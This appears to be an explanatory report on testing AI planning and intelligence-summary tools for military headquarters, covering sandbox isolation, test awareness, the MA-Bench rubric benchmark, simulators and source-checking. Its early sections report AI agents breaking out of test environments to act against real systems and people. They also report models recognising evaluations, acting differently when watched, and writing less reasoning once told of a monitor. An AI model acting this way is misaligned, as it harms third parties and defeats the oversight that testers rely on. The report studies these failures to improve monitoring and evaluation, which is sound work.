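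Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during hacking tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) puts this down to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. An agent writing an operation order has much less reason to attack anything than one taking a hacking test, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a planning tool would cause trouble. Ordinary mistakes in setting up the sandbox are more likely to recur in a military trial.

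Military trials often divide the work among a headquarters, a contractor and a network office. The headquarters may assume that the contractor has cut the sandbox's outside connection, while the contractor assumes that the network office did. One named person should therefore try to reach the outside from within the sandbox before each session and record the result, rather than rely on the contractor's description of the network.

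Someone also has to monitor the network from outside the agent. AISI had its own incident in July, during a cybersecurity test for which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) adds the sensible rule that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

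Automatic alarms can help keep agents inside a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for attempts to probe or leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's review of recent tests also found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems.

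Looking for problems afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts for affected runs, and the agent missed a set in which the model had internet access. A later search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious as the four. A trial of a planning tool produces perhaps a few hundred runs, so people can read a random sample in full to check whether the automatic search missed anything.

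### When the model recognises the test

Even a fully isolated sandbox can give misleading results if the model behaves differently there than in real use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

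A headquarters can't tell from the 96% figure how much the model's behaviour would change, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it. Anthropic's audit comes a little closer, linking signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The objection is fair, because the direction matters a great deal for a staff tool.

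A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful than usual. It might report every failed request in the sandbox but leave some out in a real headquarters, so the test would overstate its reliability. It could also be less careful because it assumes nobody will act on the order. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the model behind AISI's most serious case. They found that it often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

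That advice matters for military work because headquarters spend much of their time on exercises, which have invented enemies but use the same format for orders as real operations. A model could mistake a real operation for an exercise about as easily as it could mistake a test for a real operation. No published trial seems to have measured how often this happens with staff products, but if an agent ignored the hospital restriction because it thought the hospital was fictional, a tester shouldn't excuse it.

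Making the sandbox more realistic should make the model less likely to recognize a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a short news summary, notes that inconsistencies in data and tool responses can reveal a test to the model. In a planning packet, the clues might be 200 reports in the same prose style or a database with only two bridges. Realism alone won't solve the problem, since the tester can't know which clues the model notices.

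A tester can estimate by experiment how much the obvious signs of a test affect a particular measure. The tester takes 120 unrelated packets, makes an important database request fail in each, and splits them at random into two halves. One half keeps the obvious signs, such as exercise headings and tidy file names, and the other is disguised as well as possible. Suppose the agent reports the failure in 58 of the 60 obvious tests and 45 of the 60 disguised ones. The gap is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 34, and the lower rate is safer to plan on. If there is no gap, the agent may be consistent, or it may have recognised both halves as tests.

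Testers can also run the agent beside a live staff, where the data are real, and compare how often it reports failed requests there with how often it did in the sandbox. A lower rate with the live staff could occur because the agent recognised the sandbox as a test or because the live data are messier. Running sanitised copies of the live packets through the sandbox would help to tell which.

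## Grading an AI-drafted plan

After an agent writes its plan in the sandbox, testers can grade the plan against a list of things it should contain, or run it in a simulator and see how it turns out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public example of the first method.

### The task in MA-Bench

MA-Bench tests mission analysis, so a model has to state the problem but doesn't propose courses of action. Planning experts invented ten crises set in real places. Each comes with a packet of ten to twelve documents, including an order from higher headquarters, intelligence summaries, lists of forces, legal annexes and the commander's first guidance. The packets range from about 36,000 to about 243,000 characters. Some of the reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different headquarters don't match. The experts left out anything a staff would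 write after mission analysis, such as orders to subordinate commands, because those documents contain answers.

The model receives the whole packet in one request, with instructions to act as lead planner and write a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings. It has no search tools or simulator. An agent could also take the test, since only the brief is graded, but the published results cover single models.

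In the Gulf Guardian scenario, the Cuban government is killing civilians. Russia and China veto a United Nations resolution to protect them, and the US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast anyway. The packet also includes instructions for the staff to prepare plans for landing troops and for regime change. The staff can't take those plans further unless the national leadership decides to, and must keep them separate from the protective operation, because otherwise the other side can present the entire effort as an invasion. A brief that only retells these events gets a low grade.

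### Items, weights and the score

A rubric is the list of requirements a grader marks a draft against. The ten MA-Bench rubrics contain 1,257 pass/fail items, with 74 to 170 per scenario. Each item covers one claim, so the experts write two items for a directive to protect infrastructure and deter sabotage. A grader can check each item by reading the brief alone. Graders give no credit for style or layout.

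Other researchers have chosen not to use that last rule. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, had three people and three AI models score machine-written reports on simulated battles. Accuracy of the data analysis made up 30% of the score and attractive layout 20%, so a report that lost two points out of ten for accuracy could offset the loss with three more points for layout.

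The MA-Bench experts sorted their items into three tiers, with 400 stated, 406 assembled and 451 inferred. The answer to a stated item appears explicitly in one document. In Gulf Guardian, for example, the brief must report that the president declared the no-fly zone and warned of a forceful response to further killings. An assembled item needs facts from several places. The benchmark defines an inferred item as one that calls for a judgement found in no document. One inferred item requires the brief to bring out the tension between protecting civilians now and planning for regime change later, but this label is debatable because a paragraph in the packet contains nearly the same point.

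Every item also has a weight, which the experts fixed before any grading.

| Weight | What the item describes | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| +9 | Something without which the analysis breaks down | 484 |
| +5 | Something whose absence weakens it materially | 536 |
| +2 | A useful nuance | 80 |
| −5 | A mistake the staff could recover from | 82 |
| −9 | A critical mistake | 75 |

The negative items deduct points for specific mistakes. In the Jagged Anvil scenario, a brief loses nine points if it treats an Iranian proxy's involvement as confirmed, because the packet gives it only as a moderate-confidence assessment.

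The score is the weight of the positive items that the brief meets, minus the weight of the mistakes it makes, divided by the weight of all the positive items:

score = (positive weight met − weight of mistakes made) ÷ total positive weight

Suppose a small rubric for the brigade with the two bridges has five positive items:

- The brief gives the deadline for seizing the bridges (9, met).
- It gives the 40-tonne limit on the eastern bridge (9, missed).
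- It lists the arrival of fuel as an assumption (5, met).
- It asks for an inspection of the western bridge (5, missed).
- It mentions the hour of moonrise (2, met).

The brief also reports as fact a villager's claim that the enemy's tanks have left, a mistake worth −5 points. It earned 16 of the 30 available points, so its score is (16 − 5) ÷ 30, or about 0.37. A perfect brief scores 1, an empty page scores 0, and a brief with enough mistakes can score below 0.

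MA-Bench defines a −9 item as a mistake that "partial credit must not offset", but its formula is a weighted average, so points from other items still offset it. A brief that met all five items above and made one −9 mistake would still score 0.70. In the real rubrics, the positive items add up to about 720 points per scenario on average, so one critical mistake lowers the score by little more than 0.01. The benchmark reports the number of mistakes separately, and a headquarters choosing a tool should look at that number before the score.

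### What the models left out

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models, with at least three briefs per model for each scenario. They used GPT-5.6 as a model judge, meaning an AI model that does the grading.

The best performer, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and had a weighted score of 0.57. Grok 4.6 followed with 0.54 and Claude Opus 5 with 0.51. With only ten scenarios, each score has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the test can distinguish the top models from the bottom ones but not models with neighboring scores. The 62% counts mistakes avoided as well as requirements met, so even an empty page would get about 12%.

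Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the stated positive items, 49% of the assembled ones and 33% of the inferred ones. The rate fell in that order for every model. Briefs met 57% of the +9 items and 38% of the +5 items, so they usually did better on the main points than on the second-order points that a reviewing staff would want.

A program sorted the failures on positive items by keywords in the judge's explanations. It classed about 60% as plain omissions and fewer than 2% as wrong or unsupported statements, and it couldn't classify 28%. The low rate of wrong or unsupported statements doesn't show that models seldom invent things, because the judge is given only the rubric and the brief, not the packet. If a brief contained an invented fuel figure and no rubric item concerned fuel, the judge would have no way to catch it.

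One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian omitted the names of seven governments that offer patrols or are willing to take in Cubans. The packet lists them in a table. The brief cited the paragraph containing the table three times, but referred to the governments only in phrases such as "willing regional partners". An officer checking the citations would find them correct but would still not know which embassies to call. Another of the model's three briefs on the same packet named all seven. The first brief also failed an inferred item. It listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

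Models did best when they only had to carry forward an answer from the packet. They met 72% of the positive items on limits the staff must respect and 66% of those on the higher headquarters' intent. They were weak at anticipating what the commander would have to decide. They met 31% of the items on the commander's critical information requirements, which are the questions whose answers would settle a decision, and 38% of those on the decision points themselves. For the brigade, an information requirement might be "Can the western bridge carry tanks?", tied to the choice of crossing. The same Opus 5 brief included the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available. It left out whether the plans for landing troops and regime change were ready, and it didn't connect either question to the recommendation the national leadership would need.

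Models averaged between three and five of the listed mistakes per brief, about half of them critical. Mistakes were most frequent among the known facts, where briefs contained 44% of the listed mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes overall, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth on the weighted score. A staff with good reviewers but little time might prefer it to a model that covers more but makes more mistakes.

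The 3,000-word limit accounts for part of the low scores. Gulf Guardian has 165 items, which leaves about 18 words for each. Claude Opus 5 overran the limit in 27 of its 30 briefs and lost the excess text. When the researchers removed the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Opus 5 moved from third place to first, with 0.70. GPT-6 Astra's briefs tripled in length to about 7,000 words. The models could evidently cover more items than the limit allowed, but a commander would have a much longer document to read. Giving five of the models more or less time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08, in no consistent direction.

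### When a filter cuts the brief short

Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 0.43 because its provider's content filter, software that stops output on certain subjects, cut off all five of its briefs on Jagged Anvil and four of the five on another scenario, Pacific Harrier. The text stopped in mid-sentence with no explanation, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they stood. Without those nine briefs, the model scored 0.51, level with Opus 5.

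Both figures are useful. The lower figure reflects what a headquarters would receive, which matters when it needs a brief tonight and gets half a document. The higher figure better predicts how the same model would perform with a different filter. An officer would probably notice a brief that stops in mid-sentence, but an agent that receives the fragment from another agent may fill in the rest, so the log should record why each output ended.

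Published refusal rates vary widely. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, found that models rarely refused. The highest rate was 1.7%, but refusals tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. The worst model refused 98.2% of the time. Some models also deflected, in up to 21.3% of cases, which is harder to spot than an open refusal. Because these results are so far apart, the rate must depend heavily on the questions and the models, and a tester can't rely on a rate from another study.

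Military users may not have the public version. The Intercept (2026) obtained Pentagon paperwork that describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as built for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". The paperwork doesn't specify which requests those models should accept. Vincent also reported in September on early deployments of models tuned for military use. A headquarters therefore can't use the Fable 5.1 result to predict how often its own tool will stop. Testers have to use the exact version and filter settings that the staff will get, and repeat the sensitive packets several times. They shouldn't treat a low refusal rate as a sign of quality in itself, because a model that accepts every request will also accept a request for an unlawful order.

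### Do graders agree with one another?

To check the model judge, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four qualified military planners to grade ten briefs on nineteen items each, 190 verdicts in all. Like the judge, the planners worked without the packet.

The planners' agreement had a Fleiss kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures how far graders agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The planners failed roughly two thirds of the items, and two people failing items at random at that rate would agree about 56% of the time. A kappa of 0.42 is 42% of the way from 56% to 100%, so the planners agreed on about 74% of the items. They split two against two on 26 of the 190 items. This is moderate agreement for trained people answering yes-or-no questions about a text in front of them, and comparison with their grades can't show that any judge, human or machine, is much more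 accurate than that.

The model judge agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the items that had one. Its average kappa with individual planners was 0.40, within the range of 0.30 to 0.60 for pairs of planners. It therefore graded about as well as one more planner would, or slightly worse. When the researchers left out each planner in turn and compared that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three, the planner did a little better, at 0.52 against 0.46. These figures also somewhat overstate the judge's performance, because the researchers had picked it and its instructions partly by their results on the same 190 verdicts.

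Agreement was weakest on harmful mistakes. For the 22 possible critical mistakes on which the planners reached a majority verdict, the judge's kappa with the planners was 0.21. The published percentages imply that a majority of planners found two of these mistakes in the briefs, while the judge found the same two and eight others.

The way the judge reports its verdicts may contribute to this. It lists only the items that a brief fails, and every unlisted item counts as passed. For a negative item, "passed" means that the mistake is present, so if the judge omits a mistake that the brief avoided, the brief is marked as having made it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing wording, which may have misled the planners too, and they corrected thirteen negative items before grading the main set. Whatever the cause, the average of three to five mistakes per brief is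 less certain than the results on omissions. A simpler design would have the judge answer "present" or "absent" for every mistake, and have officers check each critical one against the packet.

The choice of judge also changes the score. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 regrade 216 of the briefs. All three judges put the models in nearly the same order, and none favoured its own company's models by more than 0.03. But GPT-6 Astra scored 0.53 with the main judge, 0.60 with Gemini and 0.64 with Claude. If a contract set the pass mark at 0.55, Astra would fail with the main judge and pass with the other two. A buyer who sets a pass mark also has to name the judge, its version and its instructions.

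How much discretion an AI judge has also affects how consistent its rulings are. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, borrowed a distinction from wargaming, where umpires either follow a rulebook or use their own judgement. AI judges ruled on 378 actions from nine games of a scripted exercise, with the dice rolls held fixed. Ruling again on the same actions changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes when the judge started from a rulebook value it could adjust, and 14 to 16% when it set the value alone. This favours narrow pass/fail items over asking a model for a mark out of ten, although Epstein concedes that nobody has yet tested whether the same effect holds for rubric grading.

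A panel of four judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. A steady total can therefore hide changes in individual verdicts. On MA-Bench, rerunning the judge moved its kappa by only 0.004. This suggests that its overall agreement is stable, but a brief's author will also want to know whether the same items failed both times.

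### What is 62% worth?

Nobody knows what a human staff would score on MA-Bench. The planners graded briefs but wrote none, because writing one takes a planning team a week or more. The best model's score of 62% therefore doesn't show that it does worse than officers. The rubrics list everything the experts thought a competent staff ought to notice, and a real staff limited to 3,000 words might also miss a third or more of it. Scoring even a handful of briefs by good staffs would help, but comparing staffs with and without AI needs separate trials.

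No one has shown that a higher-scoring brief is a better basis for planning. Close agreement between graders would not show this, because they could agree perfectly on whether a brief names seven governments even if that detail doesn't matter to the commander. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that experts rate whole briefs against the packets.

Grading a whole performance can give a very different impression. The US Army War College (2026) had panels of military and civilian faculty put four commercial models through its oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them. Students need a B or better in all three components to pass. The models were older than most of those in MA-Bench. The two results are compatible because a panel can be impressed by a well-argued answer without checking it against more than a hundred separate points. The item-by-item check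 is safer for details such as the load limit on the eastern bridge. A panel is better able to notice when a brief has all the right parts but misunderstands the problem.

Three of the four people behind MA-Bench work for Scale AI, which sells its Thunderforge planning system to the kind of headquarters the benchmark covers. The company could benefit from low scores for plain models, because they are an argument for buying a system built around those models. It could also enter such a system in its own test later. There is no sign that this commercial interest distorted the results, and the researchers have published the packets, rubrics, briefs and verdicts, so others can regrade everything.

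The packets were new to the models when the researchers ran the test, but now that the packets and rubrics are public, future models may train on them. A headquarters can copy the method but should write its own packets.

### Running the plan in a simulator

A tester can use a rubric to check whether a plan mentions fuel, but not whether the tanks would run out of it halfway. To find out, the tester can turn the plan into orders for simulated units and run the simulation.

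In *COA-GPT*, an early example from the U.S. Army, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo plan an attack across a river with four bridges. They ran the plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with one of the game's vehicles standing in for the Abrams tank. The friendly side had 16 units and the enemy had 17. The model gave each friendly unit a single order at the start, such as to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way. The enemy units went to fixed positions at the crossings and fired when a friendly unit came within range, while their aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

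A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each retreat over a bridge. For each version of the tool, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. The best version, after two rounds of human comments, came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. The game is mostly deterministic, so the 50 runs are closer to five independent results than to 50.

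COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the single order was the cause, because the human expert could redirect units throughout the battle and had the fewest losses of all. If they are right, the test measured both the quality of the plan and the effect of never changing it, whereas a real brigade would change its plan if, for example, the enemy destroyed a bridge it was driving towards.

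The points contain an unstated judgement about how heavily to weigh losses. A plan that destroys twelve enemy units and loses ten earns 20 points for the fighting, the same as one that destroys two and loses none. Many commanders would call the first plan unacceptable, and the doctrinal criteria for courses of action let them reject it. The listed rewards also include nothing for taking the objective, which was the mission. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making, criticises this approach to scoring and cites COA-GPT. It argues that rewarding enemy casualties and captured ground risks repeating old mistakes of attrition warfare, and that tests should also check whether a plan stays within legal and ethical limits.

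Running a plan in a game also won't reveal errors that depend on details the game leaves out. Goecks and Waytowich gave the model each bridge's name and the coordinates of its exit, but no load limit. If the brigade's plan sent 60-tonne tanks over a 40-tonne bridge in such a game, the tanks would get across.

The U.S. Army took COA-GPT to a large experiment at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026 and plans to refine it with soldiers' feedback. The Army's announcement includes no new performance results. The 2024 researchers had named a more realistic enemy as a goal for later simulations.

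### A plan is only as good as its opponent

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that shows how much the enemy matters. The system splits the planning of an air attack on a command centre among several agents. One looks for routes, another estimates how each would turn out, and a third writes timed orders for bombers and fighters. A program then checks the orders against fixed rules and sends back any that break them. The finished plan goes into a two-dimensional simulator, where the attackers must follow it exactly while the defenders react.

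The researchers built a defender that uses a trained language model to predict where the attackers will go. They compared it with a simpler one, which they call No_Brain, and with one run by the general-purpose model GLM-5. In the easier of two scenarios, plans by three commercial models succeeded at these rates:

| Model that wrote the plans | Against GLM-5 | Against No_Brain | Against the predicting defender |
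|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 67% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 59% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |

The same planner can look passable or hopeless depending on its opponent. A buyer who saw only the first column would think that Gemini's plans couldn't fail. The 67% figure is questionable because the appendix gives 100 repetitions as the standard, and 100 runs can't produce a rate of 66.67%. That rate and the averages printed beside it would fit a sample of three runs.

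The system's main result also depends on the opponent. Dividing the work between agents raised the success rate from 72% to 86% against No_Brain, but the full system succeeded 61% of the time against the predicting defender. Huang and colleagues also tested seven plans against defenders that differed only in their ability to predict. One plan had the highest success rate of the seven (84%) against a defender with no prediction model, and the lowest (50%) against a defender whose model had ordinary training. A staff that tested the plans in only one of these simulators would not have seen that the ranking depended on the defender.

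Huang and colleagues argue that simulation reveals weaknesses that readers miss. In a case study, a language model and human experts each ranked seven plans from their text, and a simulator produced a third ranking. The language model ranked fourth a plan that took heavy losses in the simulator and came sixth there. But the experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped. For these seven plans, the simulator added very little to what the experts had worked out by reading. This was a small set of plans, all from the same system, and experts may do worse on more complicated ones.

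This simulator tracks only positions, damage, ammunition and firing, over at most 20 seconds of simulated time. It includes no fuel convoys or hospitals, so a plan can't fail because a convoy goes missing or lose points for hitting a hospital. The attackers can't adapt when the defenders surprise them, so a plan that a competent commander would have rescued counts as a failure. The improvements the researchers list as still to be made include a third dimension, more complex terrain and the detection of deception.

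*Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which introduces another recent benchmark, COA-Bench, states such limits more openly than most. It describes its calculation of losses as a secondary check and "not a validated combat model", and its doctrine score as no substitute for expert judgement. Better evidence may exist but be secret. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, which presents a design rather than a test, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) blame security and commercial restrictions for the shortage of public tests of complete planning systems.

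For the brigade's planners, a simulator is most useful for finding where a plan fails. They can run each option against several different enemies, including one that ignores the expected positions and one that destroys a bridge on the first night, and keep the whole range of results instead of the average. An option that does fairly well against all of them is probably a better choice than one that wins easily only against the enemy the staff expected. The planners should also test the simulator itself. If they set the eastern bridge's limit at 40 tonnes and the simulator still lets a 60-tonne tank cross, they should not use it to choose between the bridges.

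## Checking an AI-written intelligence summary against its sources

The grader can compare an intelligence summary with the reports it condenses. This has to include both tracing the summary's statements back to the reports to find any that are unsupported and reading the reports for information the tool left out.

### Tracing each claim

The checker first splits the summary into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "Six enemy tanks are in the orchard" contains two: there are tanks in the orchard, and there are six of them. The checker then finds the passage in the reports that bears on each claim and marks the claim in one of four ways:

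- supported, if a report backs it as firmly as the summary states it
- unsupported, if no report backs it
- contradicted, if the reports show that it is wrong
- overstated, if the reports point that way but leave more doubt than the summary does

Suppose the brigade with the two bridges receives five reports on the second evening.

1. At 18:10 a drone crew counts six tanks in an orchard beside the western bridge.
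2. At 19:30 a patrol counts at least ten tanks in the same orchard.
3. At 20:45 a villager tells a soldier that the enemy has put explosives under the western bridge. Nobody has confirmed this.
4. At 21:20 radio operators overhear the tank company in the orchard asking for fuel by 02:00.
5. At 22:00 the engineers repeat that the eastern bridge carries only 40 tonnes, and add that they will inspect it again at 06:00.

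The AI tool turns them into this draft: "Six enemy tanks are in the orchard beside the western bridge. A patrol observed them at 19:30. The enemy has placed explosives under the bridge. The tank crews have asked for fuel by 02:00 and will withdraw before dawn. The eastern bridge is open to all vehicles, and engineers will inspect it again at 06:00."

| Claim | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks are in the orchard | Supported | Reports 1 and 2 |
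| There are six | Overstated | The patrol counted at least ten |
| A patrol observed them at 19:30 | Supported | Report 2 |
| The enemy has placed explosives under the western bridge | Overstated | One villager, unconfirmed |
| The crews have asked for fuel by 02:00 | Supported | Report 4 |
| They will withdraw before dawn | Unsupported | No report mentions a withdrawal |
| The eastern bridge is open to all vehicles | Contradicted | The limit is 40 tonnes |
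| Engineers will inspect it again at 06:00 | Supported | Report 5 |

Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total, here 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. The figure depends on how the checker splits the text. If the first sentence counts as one overstated claim, precision falls to 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, so the splitting rule should be in writing before anyone sees a draft. Harmless details also raise precision when the sources support them. Without the times of the patrol and the next inspection, precision would be 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

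The tester's private list of facts has the tank company leaving at two in the morning, so the prediction about the withdrawal is correct. It is still unsupported, because crews also ask for fuel before an attack and the tool had no basis for choosing one explanation. A claim can also match its source exactly and be false because the source is wrong. Precision measures how faithful a summary is to its reports, so the tester has to compare the reports with the facts separately.

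### Working backwards from the reports

To measure omissions, the checker lists what a sound summary of the five reports must contain. It is best to do this before reading the draft, since a draft suggests its own idea of what matters. One reasonable list has five entries:

- There are enemy tanks in the orchard.
- The two counts of them disagree.
- There may be explosives under the western bridge, according to one unconfirmed source.
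- The crews want fuel by 02:00.
- The eastern bridge carries no more than 40 tonnes.

The draft conveys the first and fourth correctly, so its coverage is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. It gets no credit for the explosives because it presents an unconfirmed rumour as fact, which would misinform a commander. A lenient checker might still give credit for mentioning them.

Neither precision nor coverage is much use alone. A summary consisting only of "enemy tanks are in the orchard" would have 100% precision but 20% coverage. The test also needs a length limit, because a tool that pasted in all five reports would score 100% on both.

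When there are two hundred reports, listing the important ones is most of the work. In a sandbox, the tester already has this list because they wrote the important reports around known facts. For a real packet, two officers can each make a list and then settle the differences. Reading twenty reports at random takes less time, but each important report then has only a one-in-ten chance of being read. It makes more sense to read every report of a type that could change the decision, such as those from the engineers.

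A model can speed up tracing claims to their sources by proposing a passage for each claim, which an officer then confirms or rejects. The officer should be more careful when the model finds no passage, or when it finds one that uses the same words as the claim. For example, "explosives under the western bridge" appears in both the draft and the villager's story, but the draft still misstates how certain the claim is.

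### Standards for analytic writing

US intelligence agencies' main rules for avoiding these mistakes are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues. The current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had only technical amendments since, and ODNI approved it again in 2023. It was written for agencies, not brigades, but analysts may adapt the standards to a product's purpose and deadline, so they can apply them to a half-page summary. Four of its nine "tradecraft" standards are most relevant to the draft about the orchard.

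| Standard | Yes-or-no test item | Result for the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | Does each important claim show what kind of source it comes from, how old it is and any reason to doubt it? | No. The villager has disappeared |
| Express uncertainty | Does each prediction carry a likelihood and the reason for the doubt? | No. The tanks "will withdraw" |
| Separate information, assumptions and judgments | Can a reader tell what somebody reported from what the drafter concluded? | No. One sentence runs the fuel request and the withdrawal together |
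| Analyse alternatives | Does the draft give another plausible explanation of the main evidence? | No. It leaves out a possible attack |

A program can do part of the checking because the directive sets precise rules for expressing likelihood. Analysts have to choose from fixed terms, each with a range: "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that the tanks will probably withdraw" breaks the rules. This is meant to keep the likelihood of an event separate from the quality of the evidence and reasoning, which the confidence level describes. A program can find sentences that combine the two, but an officer has to judge whether "likely" was the right word.

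Two other standards make good test items. A daily summary should point out any change from the previous day's judgment. A tester can check this by giving the tool two days of reports with a reversal on the second day. Analysts should also not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong". Scoring for precision discourages such judgments, because the safest way to score well is to repeat the reports and predict nothing. A fair rule is to count a judgment as supported if the draft labels it as a judgment and the reports make it reasonable.

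A draft that passed all four items in the table might read: "Enemy tanks are in the orchard beside the western bridge: a drone counted six at 18:10 and a patrol at least ten at 19:30. Their crews have asked for fuel by 02:00 and will probably move tonight, either to withdraw or to attack. One villager reports explosives under the western bridge, which nobody has confirmed. The eastern bridge carries no more than 40 tonnes." It is nine words longer than the original.

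Testers may not have to train graders from scratch, because ODNI requires every agency to review its own products against these standards and distributes rating criteria for those reviews. If the same reviewers graded AI-written and human-written summaries without knowing which were which, the test would have a human baseline.

### Which published numbers apply

Few public figures exist for the accuracy of AI-written intelligence summaries, and the numbers people quote often come from other tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models hallucinate, or invent facts. Leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of its short factual questions and up to 94% of questions about things that don't exist. Those models had to answer from memory, whereas a model summarising five reports works from supplied text, so these rates can't be applied to summaries.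 They would be more relevant to an officer who asks a chatbot about an enemy missile without supplying any documents.

Kane and Chaudhry also report a 2024 result in which Maven correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. This result measures object recognition, which is a different skill from summarizing text.

MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis, is closer to this task because the models have to write from a packet of documents that don't always agree. But the grader never saw the packets, so the results in effect measure coverage and are a much weaker measure of precision.

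A benchmark that fully resembled the task would supply many short reports that overlap and conflict, and ask for a summary of limited length. It would score separately whether the reports support the summary's claims and whether the summary includes the important information in the reports. A headquarters can build a small benchmark from training material. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the US Army's university writes fictional conflicts for its courses. The writers settle the enemy's forces and tasks first, then choose the terrain and produce orders and intelligence summaries to match, so the right answers are known before the documents are written. The tester would still need to add the late, garbled and mistaken reports that a real staff receives.

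### The staff school's test with Claude

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, which trains mid-career officers. One student group, which had no intelligence officer, used Claude in the exercise. The group had to work out which of five possible courses of action the enemy was following. The school's materials were unclassified, and the students used the commercial product instead of a military system.

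The students gave Claude the scenario documents, templates for staff products and instructions to cite its sources, use only the material provided, and stop to ask when information was missing or contradictory. They then entered 40 scenario reports word for word. After each one, Claude wrote an assessment of how the new report fitted the earlier ones and which enemy option it supported. About every ten reports, Claude also updated a spreadsheet, which the students debated.

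By the end, Claude estimated a 60 to 65% chance of an envelopment (an attack around the flank) at Lop Buri and a 30 to 35% chance of an attack near Tak Fa. It put the remaining options below 5%. As evidence for Lop Buri, it cited an air defence unit and more than 120 vehicles heading that way. As evidence against, it cited heavy bridging equipment and electronic sensors near Tak Fa, and rocket launchers too far west to support Lop Buri. Claude acknowledged that the evidence conflicted and suggested that the enemy might be preparing to exploit success on either route.

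This is decent work by the standards of Directive 203. It separates the evidence for each option and considers an alternative that the five options didn't include. But it would lose marks for vocabulary, because Claude labelled the options below 5% "denied", which is stronger than the directive's "almost no chance".

Noll and McConnell don't report which option the scenario's writers had chosen, so readers can't tell whether the assessment was right. They also don't report how a group without Claude did. The students gave more weight than Claude to the bridging equipment, but let Claude keep its own weighting to see how later reports would bear on the disagreement. The article doesn't report who turned out to be right. Noll and McConnell describe the instructions as a way for the model to "free itself from sycophancy and hallucination", but they don't report how many claims were unsupported,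 so the effect of this precaution is unknown. Noll was also a student in the group.

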